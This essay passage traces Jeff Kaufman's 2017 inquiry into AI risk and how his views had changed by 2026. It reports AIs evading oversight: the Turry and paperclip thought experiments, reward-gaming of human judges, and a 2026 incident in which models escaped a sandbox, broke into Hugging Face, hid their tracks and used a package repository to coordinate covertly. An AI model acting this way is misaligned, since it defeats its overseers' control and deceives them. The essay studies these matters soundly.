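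On 18 July, Kaufman called the hypothesis incorrect. He now described it as a guess that ML researchers who thought people could work on the risk now differed from those who didn't mainly in how far off they thought AGI was, in some combination of time and technological distance. He recommended comments by Jacob, Paul and Dario, presumably Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, whom he thanked by name at the end of the project. He did not spell out in his posts why the hypothesis was wrong, and his update included none of the probabilities he had planned to collect.

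In his September write-up, Kaufman listed reasons to do safety work even if AGI is far off. Early work can open up paths for later research, and it helps to have trained researchers and an established way of working before the problem becomes urgent. There may also be little warning between clearly limited systems and extremely capable ones. The reasons to wait are that safety research gets easier as the rest of AI advances, and that people who wait are less likely to work on something that ends up not applying. Two researchers who give the same date for AGI could weigh these considerations very differently.

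The hypothesis failed as a complete explanation, but forecasts still mattered. Even Amodei thought the work was more important the sooner AGI might arrive. Kaufman had tried to explain the disagreement with one number, but a researcher's views on transfer and on the danger itself could also change their conclusion.

### Looking for a believable catastrophe

A convincing example might have helped resolve a disagreement about how dangerous AGI would be. On 13 July, Kaufman collected the examples he had seen, and thought they all seemed "kind of silly".

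Two of them give an AI a deliberately arbitrary goal. One is Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, which Kaufman was fairly sure Bostrom hadn't meant to be realistic. The other is Muehlhauser's, in which an AI whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible turns all available resources into computers and gets rid of humans because they might interfere.

The other three examples start with something people might want. One is the 80,000 Hours story about a cancer drug. Another, from Tim Urban, is about Turry, an AI that a small company builds to write marketing notes by hand. Turry's goal is to write and test as many notes as it can and keep getting more accurate. The company breaks its own rule by connecting Turry to the internet for an hour. A month later everyone on Earth is dead, and Turry then covers the planet with stacks of paper thanking customers. In the last example, from MIRI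 researchers, a team asks an ML system for plans to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. The team would be happy with a plan to rent computers and search through possible remedies, but not with one to build huge numbers of robotic laboratories that damage the biosphere.

Kaufman complained that these stories have obvious openings for "but why wouldn't you just ...", which made critics much less willing to engage. A critic can ask why the drug company wouldn't just tell its system to reduce cancer without killing anyone, or why Turry's makers wouldn't just keep it offline. Urban tries to answer the second question by making the company afraid that a competitor will get there first, but a skeptic can reply that keeping Turry offline was a good rule and the company should have followed it. The Parkinson's example is less open to this objection because the researchers are asking how to build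 a system that reliably avoids such plans. It is also the least frightening, since a reader can easily imagine the team rejecting the plan.

Part of the trouble is that any detailed story has to include a particular mistake, which is easy to fix once someone has pointed it out. In September, Kaufman described a game that people use to show why fixing one example doesn't settle much. One player says what an AI should optimize for, and the other shows how pursuing that would lead to a world nobody wants. If the first player adds a rule against killing patients, the second might reply that the AI could keep them permanently unconscious.

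But the game assumes that the AI pursues the written goal single-mindedly and that nobody can stop it when it starts doing something terrible. Many skeptics doubted those assumptions. When they asked "why wouldn't you just", they were sometimes asking a reasonable question about how engineers work, since engineers test their systems, limit what those systems can do and switch them off when they go wrong. To persuade these skeptics, an example has to explain why those precautions fail, and the five on Kaufman's list mostly don't.

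Kaufman thought it would be very helpful for someone who took the risk seriously to put together a better example. He pointed out that with other existential risks it is very easy to say what could happen and how bad it would be. This is true of nuclear war, because the weapons exist and people have used them. It is harder to describe how a machine would defeat precautions when neither exists yet. The lack of a good example is therefore weaker evidence against the risk than it would be for a familiar technology, though it also gives a skeptic less to examine.

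Yudkowsky, Christiano and Dai all replied, and Kaufman later recommended the replies by Yudkowsky, Christiano and someone called Jim. He didn't say whether any of them had given him the kind of example he wanted.

By September he had a less silly description of the problem. It came from a comment by Christiano, though Kaufman doesn't say which post the comment was on. Christiano wrote that many tasks people care about are extremely hard to turn into precise objectives, and that a sophisticated system can game simple substitutes for them. Those tasks may then get done badly, while the world becomes more complex and is increasingly "driven by completely alien values". In this scenario, a company might see each system working well by the measure it chose. There is no hidden poison and no obvious moment when somebody should have shut a system down. But the story is vague about how the disaster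 ends, so it only partly answers a critic who wants to know what would happen.

### A warning from cryonics and nanotechnology

Silly examples could do more harm than losing an argument. In his 18 July update, Kaufman wrote about a report that had made him worry about how ML researchers would come to see the whole subject. The report, *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017), looked at how young fields grow, partly to learn lessons for Open Philanthropy's funding of work on AI risk. Two of the fields had grown very slowly: cryonics (preserving people at low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them) and molecular nanotechnology (a proposal to build things atom by atom with tiny machines).

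Muehlhauser found that early advocates of both had gone to the general public before doing much technical work. They got a lot of media attention, which seems to have annoyed scientists in neighboring fields, who felt their own "real" work was getting less. Some of these scientists also wrongly suspected that the attention had brought in a lot of money. The advocates made things worse by being dismissive of the neighboring fields, which were the most natural places to find recruits and research funding.

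According to one cryonicist, cryobiologists then changed the rules of professional societies to block cryonicists from joining, threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, and called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. The cryonicists had to build their own vessels. Muehlhauser warned that this account may be biased.

Kaufman concluded that heavy popularization before a field has had any scientific success leads scientists at its edges to oppose it. The field then can't attract the people who could do serious technical work, so it makes little progress, and researchers may start avoiding nearby topics too. He thought superintelligence risk was close to this point and "could go either way". He tentatively advised developing AI safety mainly as a field within ML, so that ML researchers wouldn't come to think of it as something only cranks do.

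The ML researcher who dismissed Yudkowsky's 2003 recruitment page, and effective altruism along with it, gave him some reason to worry. The page also fits what Muehlhauser said about dismissiveness, which Kaufman left out of his summary. Yudkowsky wrote, in a passage Kaufman quoted on 27 July, that he was tempted to say a doctorate in AI would be "negatively useful". Someone with a doctorate in AI could understandably take that badly.

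Muehlhauser was much less sure of the lesson than Kaufman's summary suggests. He had looked into cryonics and molecular nanotechnology quickly, and was very uncertain whether the hostility had slowed either field much. Both may have stayed small simply because their main claims were doubtful, in which case scientists were right to keep their distance. The same uncertainty applies to ML researchers in 2017. Some may have ignored AI risk because of who was talking about it, but that doesn't explain why Littman and Wiedenbeck doubted the Concrete Problems approach, which came from their own field.

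## How did the project end, and how does it look now?

Kaufman meant to spend a few days on the project, then extended it to about a month. On 18 July, at the start of the third week, he thought he was hitting diminishing returns and planned to wrap up in a day or so. He posted two more pieces that month but didn't publish his conclusion until 15 September, more than two weeks after he returned to Google.

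### Why the project stopped

At one point Kaufman had thought he might spend longer on the subject, and he applied for an EA Grant but withdrew at the phone interview stage. In the 18 July update, he wrote that a big lesson of the project was that he didn't like this kind of work very much. He was doing it mostly alone, and it took a kind of thinking that he enjoyed in moderation but not full-time. He liked it much more when he could talk ideas through with someone and look together for the best places to make progress. His housemate David Chudzicki helped with this, but only some of the time.

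The next day, in *Thinking about going back to earning to give*, Kaufman (2017) used this as a reason to consider going back to earning to give. Most of his best options for doing good directly involved remote work that he would have to manage largely by himself, much like the month he had just spent. He had suspected he wouldn't like working that way, and the month had confirmed it. He loved programming, and he kept coming back to openings at big technology companies in Boston. He also guessed that the project would probably lead him to conclude that work on AI risk was valuable, "but not the very most pressing thing", and he didn't think he was a good fit for the research.

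His main reservation was that the most important work needed people more than money. But he didn't think he was well suited to do that work, and he was good at earning money, which was still useful.

Kaufman had more or less settled the job question before he settled the question about AI, because most of his reasons were about him. Someone can believe that a problem is the most important in the world and still be the wrong person to work on it. Less therefore depended on his answer about AI, which probably made the write-up easier to put off.

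On 17 August, Kaufman (2017) announced in *Rejoining Google* that he would return to the company on the 28th. He also reversed both changes he had made to his giving when he left for Wave. He again aimed to give 50% of his income instead of 30%, though he wasn't sure he could manage that in 2017 with only part of a year at Google. He also went back to splitting his donations evenly between charities that do good directly and groups that try to grow effective altruism. At Wave he had planned to concentrate on the second kind, because the job was supposed to do good directly.

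Kaufman said the write-up was late because he was applying for jobs, wanted to finish some projects on the house, and kept waiting for one last set of conversation notes, which the interviewee eventually withdrew. The longer he waited, the harder it got to start. He finally described where he had got to, "in the interest of just writing the thing up".

### The September verdict

Kaufman was "not convinced that AI risk should be highly prioritized", but "also not convinced that it shouldn't". In June he had imagined either talking effective altruists out of the field or talking some of his ML friends into it. His conclusion left him with little to tell either group, and it was less definite than the one he had predicted in July.

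Kaufman thought it was useful to have some people working on AI safety, but he found it hard to say how many and was undecided about how high a priority the risk should have.

Kaufman's main difficulty was that very smart researchers disagreed widely about how capable ML systems already were, how capable they would soon be, and how anyone could influence their development. People confidently told him things that others thought were absurd. Among those who worried about superintelligence, he heard views ranging from "overwhelmingly likely to go badly" to "overwhelmingly likely to go well".

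Kaufman pointed out that many of the things people wanted to do about the risk didn't depend much on which of these was right, as long as the chance of disaster was high enough to be worth trying to reduce. This is a good argument for having some safety researchers, but it doesn't help much with ranking causes, because AI could rank very differently against malaria at a 50% risk than at a 1% risk.

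Kaufman did come to think that AGI was still pretty far off, both in years and in the technical work required. He still expected ML to have an enormous effect on society, and believed existing technology was already enough to cause massive unemployment, even if computers stopped getting faster and nobody had another theoretical insight.

Kaufman was also not optimistic about MIRI's approach. The best summary he had seen of the case for it came from Daniel Dewey, a program officer at Open Philanthropy. Dewey's version doesn't depend on any particular way an AI might fail, because a good theory would protect designers against mistakes nobody has thought of yet. Kaufman found Dewey's own assessment of MIRI's work and Open Philanthropy's 2016 explanation of its grant to MIRI reasonable, and neither made him hopeful.

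Kaufman was also very skeptical in general that theoretical work advances engineering fields, except by consolidating what people already know. He said this view came mostly from his experience with academic computer science papers, which is a thin basis for such a broad claim. Public-key cryptography, which protects most internet traffic, is a counterexample, because it depends on number theory that mathematicians developed without that use in mind. But cryptographers can test their schemes by trying to break them, whereas Littman's complaint was that the AI risk community wasn't testing its deductions against the world.

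Kaufman thought most of the current value of safety work was in building a field that would be ready if the problem became urgent. Building that field would have taken a lot of effort away from other work if the research had no other use, but making current systems safer was generally good ML as well. He still worried about the split he had warned of in July, because many of the researchers he talked to had a low opinion of MIRI's work and of Elon Musk's recent comments about AI.

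He thought the research would be moderately more efficient later, and more attractive to established researchers. He therefore favored slow, consistent growth, with the people best suited to the field joining it.

This advice depends heavily on his view that AGI was far away. A field that starts with 50 researchers and grows by 20% a year has about 125 after five years, 310 after ten and 1,900 after twenty. Slow growth works well if the researchers have twenty years to prepare, but if they have only five, waiting until the work is more efficient could mean doing most of it too late.

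### Later attempts to explain the disagreement

Kaufman suggested bringing people with different views together, where they could understand each other faster than they could through him. The Forecasting Research Institute has since tried this on a much larger scale. Its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, for four months. Hadshar explained in a post written with the institute that participants deliberated in four stages. Unlike Kaufman's interviewees, they had incentives to make accurate forecasts and to give persuasive reasons for them.

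The tournament revealed large disagreements between specialists and generalist forecasters about the main risks to humanity. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought skeptics and worried people together to find out why they disagreed about AI. Kaufman had also noticed a gap between two groups and then asked for their reasons, but his groups were different. In 2017 he compared effective altruists with ML researchers, so the skeptics he talked to were the ones with the technical expertise. A gap between specialists in a risk and good general forecasters could have quite different causes.

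Other researchers used only interviews. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on 17 interviews with AI safety experts about how human-level AI would arrive, what might go wrong and what the field should do. The interviews were semi-structured, with broadly the same questions for everyone and room to follow up on the answers, so they are easier to compare than Kaufman's.

Many of the experts McLean interviewed held what he called traditional views, such as that the main threat is a takeover by AI with the wrong goals. But he found more opposition to these views than he had expected, and the field seemed more divided on important questions than an outsider might think. Kaufman had noticed something similar in July 2017, when he stopped describing the dispute as one between two sides. This disagreement is also weak evidence against the idea that people in AI safety mostly repeat what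 they hear from each other, because a group like that should agree more. But McLean interviewed only people in the field, so his results don't show why other ML researchers had stayed out of the field.

### Technical distance in late 2026

In his July update, Kaufman mentions a bet at 1:9 odds with someone called Dave on whether driverless cars would arrive within ten years. Whoever staked the smaller amount would profit on average if their chance of winning were above 10%. The ten years end in July 2027. Companies already sell rides in driverless cars in several American cities, so the result may depend on what he and Dave agreed would count.

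The larger forecast has done badly. In 2017 Kaufman thought a lot of technical work still separated existing systems from AGI, and Littman and Wiedenbeck both expected AGI to need new ideas about what intelligence is. Systems built on deep learning now write software, work together in large groups and do some of the research that goes into their successors. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists four drivers of this progress: training on huge amounts of data, reinforcement learning, letting a model compute for longer before it answers, and software that lets it act as an agent. All four were still working in October 2026. They are much closer to the extensions and scaling that Amodei described than to a new theory of intelligence, though a defender of Littman could call some of them breakthroughs. The forecast's timing is harder to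 score because Kaufman never said how many years "pretty far" meant.

He was not alone in this. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and now thinks he too underestimated the pace.

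The bad forecast also weakens Wiedenbeck's objection to the Concrete Problems approach, which was that AGI would look too different for the work to help. AI companies now routinely train their chatbots with descendants of the human preferences method, so the work did apply to far more capable systems. The method may not make those systems safe, though, because a model can learn to please the people judging it without doing what they want.

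### The risk in late 2026

People who were right about the pace of AI progress could still be wrong about the danger. Amodei linked the two in 2017, when he expected much more risk if extending and scaling existing methods were enough to reach AGI. Those steps now look likely to be enough, but rapid progress alone doesn't show that people will lose control of AGI.

Amodei and Christiano are both worried in any case. In September 2026, Christiano said there was now "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. The same month, Amodei called on AI labs and governments to cooperate in pacing the development of frontier AI, with more outside observers. He also warned that AI might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months,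 as Franzen (2026) reported in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. Franzen also describes how, just before that warning, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September, saying that neither company was acting responsibly.

Coxon's complaint fits Amodei's 2017 remark to Kaufman that companies tend to underinvest in safety. Amodei now runs one of the companies. He has much better information than he had then, but also a commercial interest in how governments respond, so his warnings are harder to interpret than when he was a research scientist.

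Other people accept that AI is powerful but reject this picture of the danger. Franzen is less worried about AI killing everyone than about some people using it to oppress, hurt and kill others. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but which they still call normal technologies. They object to treating AI like a separate species that is highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. Littman's objection in 2017 was mostly about timing, while Narayanan and Kapoor question whether to think of AI as a potential superintelligence at all.

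Kaufman has moved a long way towards the views of Amodei and Christiano. His index lists no posts under his AI risk tag between the September 2017 conclusion and November 2024, although he returned to his old argument about global poverty in 2022. The June 2017 post now links to a retrospective called *Reviewing my 2017 AI Risk Project*. By November 2026 he was going to protests. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Kaufman, 2026), written the day after one of them, discusses a 1960s paper in which the mathematician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion", with machines designing ever better machines. Kaufman thought that disastrous mistakes were likely at the current "frantic pace". He still didn't consider himself an ML expert, and he left the more technical parts of Good's paper to an appendix written by Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

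On 5 December, in *Why I'm Scared About AI*, Kaufman (2026) compared the AI companies to people who have strapped everyone into a half-built airplane and are accelerating towards the edge of a canyon. They might finish it in time, but he wanted them to brake and build it carefully. Part of his evidence was an incident that summer in which OpenAI models broke out of an environment meant to keep them off the internet, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hide their tracks. The models coordinated by using a package repository, where programmers share code, as a message board. Nobody was hurt, but the developers weren't watching closely enough to notice.

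This is much nearer to the kind of example Kaufman couldn't find in 2017. Skeptics could ask why Turry's makers wouldn't just keep it offline, but here the developers tried to do that and failed. The incident wasn't a catastrophe, and a skeptic can reasonably say that better monitoring would have caught it. But it does show that a company may not take even an obvious precaution.

In 2017, disagreement among experts left Kaufman undecided. He thought AGI was far away and that researchers had time to learn more before they acted. He now thinks there may be very little time left to influence what happens, and he says nobody should be confident that AI will go well. He can hold that view without having settled the 2017 dispute, because disagreement among experts is a reason not to be confident.
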